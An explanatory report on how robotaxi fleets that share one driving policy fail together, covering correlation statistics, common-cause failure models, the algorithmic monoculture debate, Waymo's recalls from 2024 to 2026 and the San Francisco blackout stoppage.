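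The model also treats policy failures as random events, although a DQN chooses the same wrong action each time it receives the same input. Its failure rate depends on how often it encounters a trigger, which is an event or condition that brings out a flaw.

### When copies fail alike

An input that misleads one copy of the policy misleads every copy that receives it. Two real cars never receive exactly the same input, though. One may have a worn sensor, be slightly further to the left or take its camera image a few milliseconds later.

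Whether such differences change what a car does depends on how far the wrong action's Q-value exceeds the right one's. Suppose the cars should brake, and ordinary variation between them can shift each Q-value by up to 0.3. If the network's Q-values are 5.0 for driving on and 3.0 for braking, every car drives on. If the Q-value for braking is 4.9 instead, some cars brake and others don't.

Gao and colleagues found both patterns when they started each model from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds before each turn. For all but one model, the outcome depended on the start in 23–41% of turns. In the other turns, the model either passed from every start or failed from every start.

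The car's heading as it entered the junction mattered far more than its position. The researchers retested three of the models on turns they had passed, this time with the car rotated by 4 degrees. The models failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, depending on the model, but only when the rotation was in one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. Adjusting the planned path for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, prevented about half of the failures.

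Sensor wear and timing could have similar effects, since they also change the network's input, but this experiment didn't vary them. The results suggest that a developer should test each junction from several headings, because a single successful run could miss a flaw that other cars in the fleet would soon encounter.

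## Why a shared flaw changes the risk of the whole fleet

Failures are more likely to cluster in a fleet whose cars all run the same network than in one whose cars all run different networks, because every car shares the same flaws. The average number of failures need not be higher.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose a fleet has $N$ cars, and each has a probability $p$ of failing on a given day. A failure is any event the company chooses to count, such as a crash or a stop in a traffic lane. On average $Np$ cars fail per day, whether or not the failures are connected. The failure correlation $r$ affects how much the daily number varies around that average. It measures how strongly one car's failure is linked to another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $r = 0$ the failures are unrelated, and with $r = 1$ either every car fails or none does.

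The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures the spread. Each car adds $p(1-p)$ to it, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of cars adds $r\,p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The table gives it for 4,000 cars that each fail with probability 0.001 a day.

| Failure correlation | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
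|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 | 4 | 126 |

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but 4,000 cars form almost 16 million ordered pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

If each of 4,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day and the failures are independent, 12 or more cars would fail on the same day only about once in three years. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 4,000 cars would fail together on one day in 1,000, on average, and none would fail on the other days.

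When cars share a network, chance in training can make their failures correlated even if no two cars ever meet the same event. Say that nine out of ten trained networks are good and fail with probability 0.0005 a day, while the tenth is bad and fails with probability 0.0055. If every car has its own network, the fleet contains about 400 bad ones and has about 4 failures a day. If all the cars share one network, the fleet has a 90% chance of averaging 2 failures a day and a 10% chance of averaging 22. The expected number is still 4, but the fleet's failure rate now depends on a single training run. Before the company knows which network it has, the correlation between two cars' failures is about 0.002, and the standard deviation of the fleet's daily failures is about 6.

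These examples hold $p$ fixed to isolate the spread. In practice, a shared network may well fail less often, because it can learn from every car's experience.

### Separate triggers and shared triggers

Suppose the company did get a bad network, one that mistakes the overhanging load of a certain kind of trailer for open road. One car meets such a trailer in Phoenix on Monday, and another meets one in Atlanta on Thursday. Every car has the flaw, but the cars encounter these trailers independently, so the daily number of failures varies no more than it would if the cars had unrelated flaws. Similar crashes keep happening in different places until the company corrects the network, which is what recalls are for. Because the crashes are spread out, local emergency services can handle each one, but the pattern is easy to miss.

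When a blackout turns off a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars encounter the problem within minutes. Each car may respond in a fairly harmless way, such as stopping to request remote assistance. But together they can block intersections, delay ambulances and send more requests than the staff can answer, so they can do serious harm without any collisions.

The spread matters because harm can grow faster than the number of stopped cars. Ten cars that stop at one intersection can close it, whereas the same ten stopping in separate towns would cause only short delays. Insurers have an interest in this too. *Developing News*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, gives vehicles that stop operating during blackouts or fog as an example of a new or newly important risk factor.

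Cars can also fail together for reasons outside the driving policy. The 96 robots that shared a policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had 30 breakdowns. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, such as a full memory or an interrupted connection. Hardware caused nine, and in the other two a robot wasn't ready. Giving each robot its own policy would probably have prevented few of these breakdowns.

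### The beta-factor model

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate machines fail for one shared reason, and they have long had to estimate how often this happens. A nuclear plant, for example, has backup pumps in case the main one fails, but a backup is of little use if the same bad part stops both.

The simplest estimate is the beta-factor model. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, splits each component's failure probability $Q$ into two parts:

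$$Q = (1-\beta)Q + \beta Q.$$

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers events that disable the whole group at once. $\beta$ is the second part's share of the total.

Suppose each of two pumps, one a backup for the other, fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability one in a million. If $\beta$ is 5%, a common cause disables both with probability one in 20,000, which is about 50 times more likely.

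*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives generic values of $\beta$ from about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Copies of a network share their entire design, so a value measured on well-separated pumps is a poor estimate for them.

When the daily failure probability is small, $\beta$ is almost the same as the failure correlation $r$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the 4,000 cars have about 3.96 separate failures a day, and a common cause stops all of them once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The standard deviation of the number of daily failures is about 13, as in the table.

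But a fleet can have the same correlation and a very different pattern of failures. If fog comes on one day in 11 and gives each car a 1.1% chance of failing, and no car fails on the other days, the average is again 4 failures a day and the standard deviation about 13. This company has about 44 failures in a day every week or two, while the other company will probably never see its catastrophe. A company therefore needs to know how many cars an event typically affects as well as how strongly failures are correlated between pairs of cars.

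The beta-factor model can't supply this, because it allows only failures of one component or of the entire group. The NRC still considers it useful when data are scarce, but uses alpha factors in its own plant models. An alpha factor is the share of failure events that disable exactly $k$ components:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of such events. Say that a fleet's log has 97 events with one car each, two with ten cars and one with 200. Only 1% of the events are large, but that one event accounts for 200 of the 317 car failures, or 63%. If the company counted only events, it would underrate its main problem.

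Backups within a single car can also share a flaw. A second computer that runs the same network protects against a broken chip, but not against a flaw in the network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar distinction between faults and inadequate design. Technical measures can often keep a hardware or software fault in one part from affecting another. When the parts work as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, using different kinds of sensors can reduce the shared influences but can't eliminate them.

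### Why a larger fleet doesn't average out a shared shock

Companies often rely on size to make losses predictable. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show when this fails for fleets of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In their model, the harm from one agent is the sum of an independent part, with average $\mu$, and a common shock. The shock occurs with probability $q$ and adds an average harm of $M$ per agent across the whole fleet.

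They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1% of days. If $w$ is the share of days that count as the worst, and shocks are no more common than that, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet approaches

$$\frac{Mq}{w} + \mu.$$

The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula, so adding more doesn't help. As an invented example, suppose ordinary mishaps cost a car fleet \$2 per car per day, and a shock costing \$500 per car comes on one day in 1,000. The average daily cost is \$2.50 per car, but the worst 1% of days cost \$52 per car on average. If independent mishaps caused the whole \$2.50, even the worst days in a very large fleet would cost only about \$2.50 per car.

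The model fits a faulty software update that reaches every car overnight. It fits a blackout less well, because blackouts are usually local. If the fleet were spread evenly over ten cities that had separate blackouts, the worst day would cost about \$52 per car instead of \$502. But there would be about ten such days in 1,000, so the average cost over the worst 1% of days would hardly change. Spreading the fleet out makes the worst day milder without making bad days rarer. It offers no protection against the faulty update, though staged release does.

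For a flaw with separate triggers, such as the one with the trailer, the formula's first term is zero. Daily harm in a large fleet then stays close to its average, though that average is higher than it would be without the flaw.

Two other results from Nagaraj and Lee carry over less well:

- They show that a compromise can spread from agent to agent through shared tools and credentials, and that dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits an outbreak. Independent copies of a driving policy can't spread a flaw this way, but every car already has it.
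- They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a common shock when the harm is irreversible. A crash is irreversible too, but with separate triggers the company has time between crashes. If it notices the first, it can prevent later ones.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with entirely different models can share a risk if they imitate one another more under stress. Traffic is similar, because a car has to stop when the cars ahead of it stop, whatever network it uses. Using different software in different cars therefore wouldn't by itself prevent a jam.

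### How soon a fleet meets a rare flaw

If each car drives 100 miles a day and the network has a flaw whose trigger occurs once per million miles, a single car would encounter the trigger about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. The 4,000 cars together drive 400,000 miles a day, so the fleet would encounter it every 2.5 days on average, or 146 times a year.

If every car had its own network with its own equally rare flaw, the fleet would also have 146 failures a year. But each failure would expose a flaw in only one car, so after a year of corrections more than 3,800 cars would still have their flaws, whereas a single correction to a shared network would protect all 4,000.

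How much harm a shared flaw does before it is gone depends on two delays. Suppose the company needs three failures to recognize the pattern and then 20 days to correct the network, while the cars keep driving. If the fleet meets the flaw $R$ times a day, the expected number of failures is

$$3 + 20R.$$

| Fleet size | Time until the third failure | Failures before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 car | 82 years | 3 |
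| 4,000 cars | 7.5 days | 11 |
| 40,000 cars | 18 hours | 83 |

Recognizing the flaw takes three failures at any fleet size, so a larger fleet recognizes it sooner. But the number of failures during the 20-day correction grows with the fleet. A growing company therefore has to respond faster to keep the damage from each flaw constant, for example by keeping its cars away from the trigger until the new network is ready.

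This assumes that the company notices the failures. A crash is hard to overlook, but a car that passes too close to a cyclist may leave nothing in the log. In that case, the whole fleet is still exposed to the flaw, and the company learns nothing that would help fix it.

### What failure-free miles can show

Miles without a failure are evidence too. If a failure has probability $p$ in each mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ failure-free miles, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that

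$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the developer needs three million miles without a failure to show that it happens less than once per million miles. The fleet drives that far in 7.5 days, but a single car would need 82 years.

The calculation treats every mile as an independent test of the same network under the same conditions. Three million miles driven in a dry week in July provide almost no evidence about ice. Strictly speaking, an update that changes the weights also restarts the count, although the old miles remain useful if the change was small.

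Shared triggers weaken the evidence much more. When a blackout hits a city, all 4,000 cars there face the same event, so they don't provide 4,000 independent tests. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet-wide stoppage happens on fewer than one day in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 days without one, which is more than eight years, no matter how many cars it adds.

The variance formula covers the cases in between. When the daily failures of $N$ cars have correlation $r$, the fleet provides as much information about the failure rate as this number of independent cars:

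$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.01$, 4,000 cars provide about as much evidence as 98 independent ones. So the miles a company has driven can be strong evidence about how its cars handle trailers but weak evidence about how they handle blackouts.

### The debate about algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have discussed similar questions about hiring and lending decisions. They borrow the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use it to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They accept the usual worry that everyone then fails together when conditions change, but show that monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions.

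In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own rankings. When both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking, its first choice is often still available, and that choice is based on a separate judgment of the candidates.

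Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

$$H = \frac{\text{observed rate at which all systems fail}}{\text{product of their separate failure rates}}.$$

If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, both will fail the same person 1% of the time. If both actually do so 5% of the time, $H$, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is 5. In experiments on three datasets, systems with shared training data reliably had higher values of $H$. Building systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the developer adapted it to each task.

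Raghavan later became more sceptical about the harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results come directly from one ranking.

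Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, firms with independent algorithms hired better candidates than firms sharing one algorithm of the same quality. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the independent estimates did best. They admit that building such a combination may be too costly in practice.

### Which arguments carry over to cars

The reply about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to driving. Someone who gets a job takes it from another candidate, but the number of crashes isn't fixed. If a network fails to recognize people in wheelchairs, every car that encounters a wheelchair user can make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that monoculture can exclude more people when there is no limit on the number of identical decisions. Their example is film awards, which could all go to the same actor. They leave the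 question open for medicine and criminal justice and don't discuss driving.

Bommasani and colleagues' concern for individuals therefore applies to road users. A person whom one car fails to recognize is more likely to be recognized by the next if the cars run different policies. A single policy might cause the same number of injuries on average, but they would happen to the same kinds of people.

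Their measure carries over as well, because it needs only a record of failures. For two cars with the same failure probability,

$$H = 1 + \frac{r(1-p)}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, $H$ is about 11, so two cars fail on the same day about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The finding about training data is only suggestive for driving, because it comes from systems that sort people into categories.

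Still, there is a theoretical reason to expect separate networks trained on the same records to share some flaws. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, point out that if a rare case is missing from shared data, every model trained on those data can fail on it. Retraining with different random choices helps when chance in training caused the error, but not when the data lack the case.

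For rare events, training one network on all of a company's data is better on average than dividing the data among several networks, and the worst case, in which no car has learned from the event, is no more likely. Suppose the company has three million miles of records, and a dangerous situation comes up once per million miles. By the formula behind the rule of three, there is about a 5% chance that the situation is missing from all the records, so that a single network trained on everything has missed it. If three networks each train on a third of the records, the chance that all three have missed it is still about 5%, but each one has a 37% chance of having missed it. However, having the situation in the records doesn't guarantee that a network learns to handle it.

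Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox applies only when cars compete for something they can't share, such as a parking space or a gap in traffic, so it doesn't apply to avoiding a pedestrian. Their model also has two firms that each pursue their own interests, while a fleet has one owner, who can consider the total result and choose a mixture of policies if that is better.

Combining several networks into one, as Hedden and Raghavan suggest for hiring, could make each car fail less often. But if all the cars ran the same combination, they would still share any remaining flaws, so the method reduces $p$ more reliably than $r$. Every car would also need enough computing power to run several networks or a distilled version of them.

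The argument that using one algorithm makes faults easier to find is stronger for cars than for hiring, because a crash is usually obvious, while an employer rarely learns that a rejected candidate would have done well.

When several companies use one network, as Wayve hopes carmakers will, the situation is again the one in the original debate. Each carmaker might look only at its own cars, so three failures caused by the same flaw in three brands could seem unrelated. In the calculations of spread and exposure, $N$ is the number of cars running the network, whatever their brand, but the companies can learn from incidents across all $N$ cars only if they share their records.

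## The same mistake in car after car: the recall record

In the United States, the best public evidence of flaws shared by a whole fleet comes from recalls. When a company recalls vehicles to correct a safety defect, it reports the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update.

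Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since February 2024, and the table covers six of them. The figures for the first four come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, and those for the two November recalls come from Rivers and from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Recalled driving system | Incidents reported | From first incident to fix in every car |
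|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle towed at an angle, February 2024 | 444 | 5th generation, before the release of December 20, 2023 | 2 collisions | 32 days |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 5th generation, from the release of August 20, 2025 until that of November 5 | 12 citations | 56 days, but violations continued |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 5th and 6th generation | 1 | Driving limits the same day, final fix still in development in May |
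| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 5th generation | 13 | 79 days |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th generation | 11 | No fix by November 30 |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th generation | 1 collision | Update complete on November 6 |

In each of the first four reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A software flaw is in every car that runs the affected version. A recall for a mechanical part, by contrast, often includes many vehicles without the defect, because only some received a part from the bad batch.

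The four reports don't show that a learned policy was at fault. Waymo doesn't mention machine learning in any of them, and journalists covering the November recalls don't blame it either. A learned component may well have contributed to some of these errors, since much of Waymo's software is learned, but that is an inference.

### Several cars at one obstacle

The clearest case of two cars making the same mistake happened in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. Waymo describes it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and no one was hurt.

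Waymo said the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. Both cars ran software with this flaw and met the same rare trigger. No company could have corrected and tested a network in the few minutes between the collisions, so only a warning about the tow truck's location could have helped the second car.

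The report doesn't give the number of Waymo cars that passed the pickup without hitting it. If the two that hit it were the only ones to encounter it, the flaw made a collision almost certain. If 20 encountered it, 18 got past, perhaps because they were in another lane.

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into one construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes the entries as separate occasions, so the cars may have arrived one after another, as in Phoenix. A closure can stay in place for hours, and every car that reaches it could make the same mistake. As in Phoenix, there is no figure for how many cars handled the closure correctly.

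Two other Waymo recalls concerned fixed obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles that might hit a pole, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 that might hit gates or chains.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early.

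According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the error came from a bad interaction between two parts of the software. The cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the error before. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it move on.

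An ordinary update gave the whole fleet a new flaw. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. In October, engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and 17, ahead of its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

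School districts counted more incidents. The district in Austin, Texas, reported 19. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo sent it a letter on November 5 with reassurances about the updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the correction yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17.

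That can't explain the later violations. Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest violation on January 12, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Atlanta's schools reported six violations.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That statement describes when the incidents happened and is not yet a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The problem may have shrunk or ended during the spring,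 although a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going.

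Perception was therefore good enough here, but the system chose the wrong action. Of all the recalls, this one comes closest to a flaw in a driving policy, though Waymo doesn't say whether a learned network or a written rule made the choice. The flaw was in the fifth generation of the driving system and remained in the sixth.

On the day of the incident, Waymo responded to one car's mistake by limiting where and when all 3,791 cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. These limits keep cars away from flooded roads but don't fix the flaw, so they work only as well as Waymo can predict which roads will flood.

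### Work zones and closed lanes

Waymo's most persistent problem has been closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six events in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a pre-planned freeway construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to detect and respond to closures.

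On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones. The company stopped freeway driving again the next day. It names two possible causes:

- The software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.
- It failed to recognize the construction zone.

These causes need different corrections, and Waymo's June 2026 update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also made it easier for remote assistance staff, who answer queries from cars, to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless car had the update.

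Eight more incidents with closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Rivers and to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes the recall report.

It is unclear whether these were the three cars near Burlingame. Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated the Burlingame entries to November 5. Either one of the dates is wrong or two groups of three cars made the same kind of mistake within a week. The date matters for judging the update, because an entry on November 5 came before it and one on November 9 came after it.

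Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways.

#### The officer who disappeared from view

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The published accounts don't explain how the software responded while the view was blocked.

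A plain DQN could easily make this kind of mistake because it uses only the current view, which looks the same whether an officer is hidden or absent. A network with memory, like the one Tram and colleagues tested, might do better. It is unknown whether Waymo's software lacked such memory.

### California's freeway order

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The agency announced the order on November 17 and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The main reason was that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working, despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

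The department cited the three entries on Highway 101 and an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while workers remove debris. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Only one car did this, so the incident is evidence of a flaw but not of several cars making the same mistake.

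Waymo has to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company said it was working with the state to resume service. It still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

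The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had allowed its cars onto freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Public freeway rides had begun only a year earlier. Safety problems had now halted those rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

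The DMV in effect treated the whole fleet as one driver. When a person drives into a construction zone, the state can suspend that person's licence without restricting other drivers. Here, every Waymo car had to stay off the state's freeways because a small number of them made mistakes. This is reasonable if the cars share the software that caused the mistakes, because a car that hasn't yet encountered a closed lane is no safer than one that has.

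The department had already acted against another fleet in 2023. That October, a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. The company traced the error to its collision-detection software, which made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. The flaw was discovered through a single car's crash, so the case is evidence that one mistake can ground a fleet, but not that several cars repeated it.

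### Why the errors came back

Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, wrote *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* after the June recall. He argues that Waymo's way of making quick corrections is itself at fault. He says Waymo announced quick fixes for problems with floods, school buses and construction zones, kept driving, and then had further incidents of each kind. He also points out that each recall came only after prominent news stories, though he admits this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls. The later incidents in November strengthen his point about construction zones.

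His criticism fits the Phoenix restrictions well. After its cars entered planned construction zones, Waymo responded partly by giving them better information about closures. But a list of planned closures can't account for closures that start early or that crews set up in an emergency, and it won't stop a car that misreads the cones. Koopman concludes that such restrictions are hard to get right because no company can track every hazard in real time.

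Another possible reason is that several flaws can produce the same behaviour. The school-bus recall corrected one error, in which a car moved on because it seemed to be in the bus's way. A car that failed to recognize the stop arm would also pass the bus, and the correction might not prevent that, though the update included other improvements around school buses. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

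In both the school-bus and construction-zone errors, Waymo says, the software prioritized the wrong one of two reasonable aims. It put clearing the way for a bus above waiting for it, and avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of a construction zone. Software that balances such aims correctly in one scene may still get the balance wrong in the next.

A DQN shows how this could happen in a learned policy. Suppose a network assigns a value of 3.0 to waiting for a stopped school bus and 3.4 to driving on, so the car drives on. The developer retrains it on more records of school buses, which raises the value of waiting to 3.9. But in a scene where a parked van hides half the bus, the same training raises the value of waiting only from 2.8 to 3.2. If driving on is still worth 3.4 there, every car running the corrected network will pass the half-hidden bus. The numbers are invented, and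 Waymo's software doesn't choose actions this way, but a correction to any network that generalizes from examples can work in some scenes and fail in others.

Koopman asks whether the difficulty is "a surprise downside" of a switch to end-to-end machine learning. Waymo says it doesn't use a single network from pixels to steering, and its reports give too little detail to answer his question.

The fleet has also grown: the first recall in the table covered 444 vehicles, and the last, less than three years later, covered 4,488. If each car had kept making mistakes at the same rate, the fleet would now have about ten times as many incidents. The count can therefore rise even while the rate per mile falls. Fleet growth doesn't excuse three cars entering closed lanes three days after an update, but the counts alone don't show whether the software is getting worse.

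### Corrections that reach every car

Waymo owns the recalled cars and installs updates itself, so it doesn't have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a dealer. In three of the six cases (the towed pickup, the school buses and the police hand signals), it had finished installing the correction before it filed the recall, so the recall was mostly a public record of the repair.

A fleet can correct all its cars after one of them makes a mistake, but when one person learns from passing a school bus, millions of other drivers don't. The flood recall is the best example of this advantage, since it followed a single incident with an empty car.

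The speed of updates is also a risk. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus error, and Waymo later sent the correction through the same channel. About two months passed between the release's broad deployment and the correction's full installation, and during that time the cars handled school buses worse than they had before.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Published comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do. In December 2025, the company said its cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That means one-twelfth as many, or about 92% fewer. According to Rivers, the company now puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

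Waymo produced both figures. It has the most complete data on its cars but also a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison depends on which human drivers and roads it uses as a benchmark. Waymo says the benchmarks are statistically comparable, according to Claims Journal.

If the figures are roughly right, they are a strong argument for the fleet as a whole. A shared policy with several known flaws can still be much safer on average than the drivers it replaces, because people drive drunk, speed and look at their phones. Taking the cars off the road because of a rare error could then cause more crashes than it prevents. Restricting them only where the error occurs, as California did with freeways, keeps more of the safety benefit.

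But crash rates barely reflect the behaviour behind most of these recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus error or the closed-lane incidents, so those incidents don't add to a crash rate, even though they put children and road workers at risk. A long run of near misses may also be a poor guide to how bad the first collision would be. Even a collision with a construction crew might barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

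A crash rate also combines all kinds of driving. A fleet could have 95% fewer serious crashes overall and still be worse than people at one task, such as stopping for a school bus. Comparing the two would require the number of violations per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, and the company said it believed the November 2025 update had made its cars better than people at stopping for the buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall report doesn't include the rates behind that belief, and Austin recorded more violations after the update.

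## When many cars stop at the same time

Most of the incidents behind the recalls involved a few cars at a time, but on two other evenings, many cars from one fleet stopped in traffic together. Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco during a blackout on December 20, 2025. Cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Waymo's driving software and support staff both contributed to the San Francisco stoppage, but the driving policy may have played no part in the Wuhan one.

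### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is Waymo's (2026) response to the commission's questions. The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

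| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals lose power. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them at first. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for remote assistance rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes. |
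| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for a fire in Chinatown. A Waymo car blocks one of their units. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless-car incidents than at any other time that day. |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the surge can't explain every blockage.

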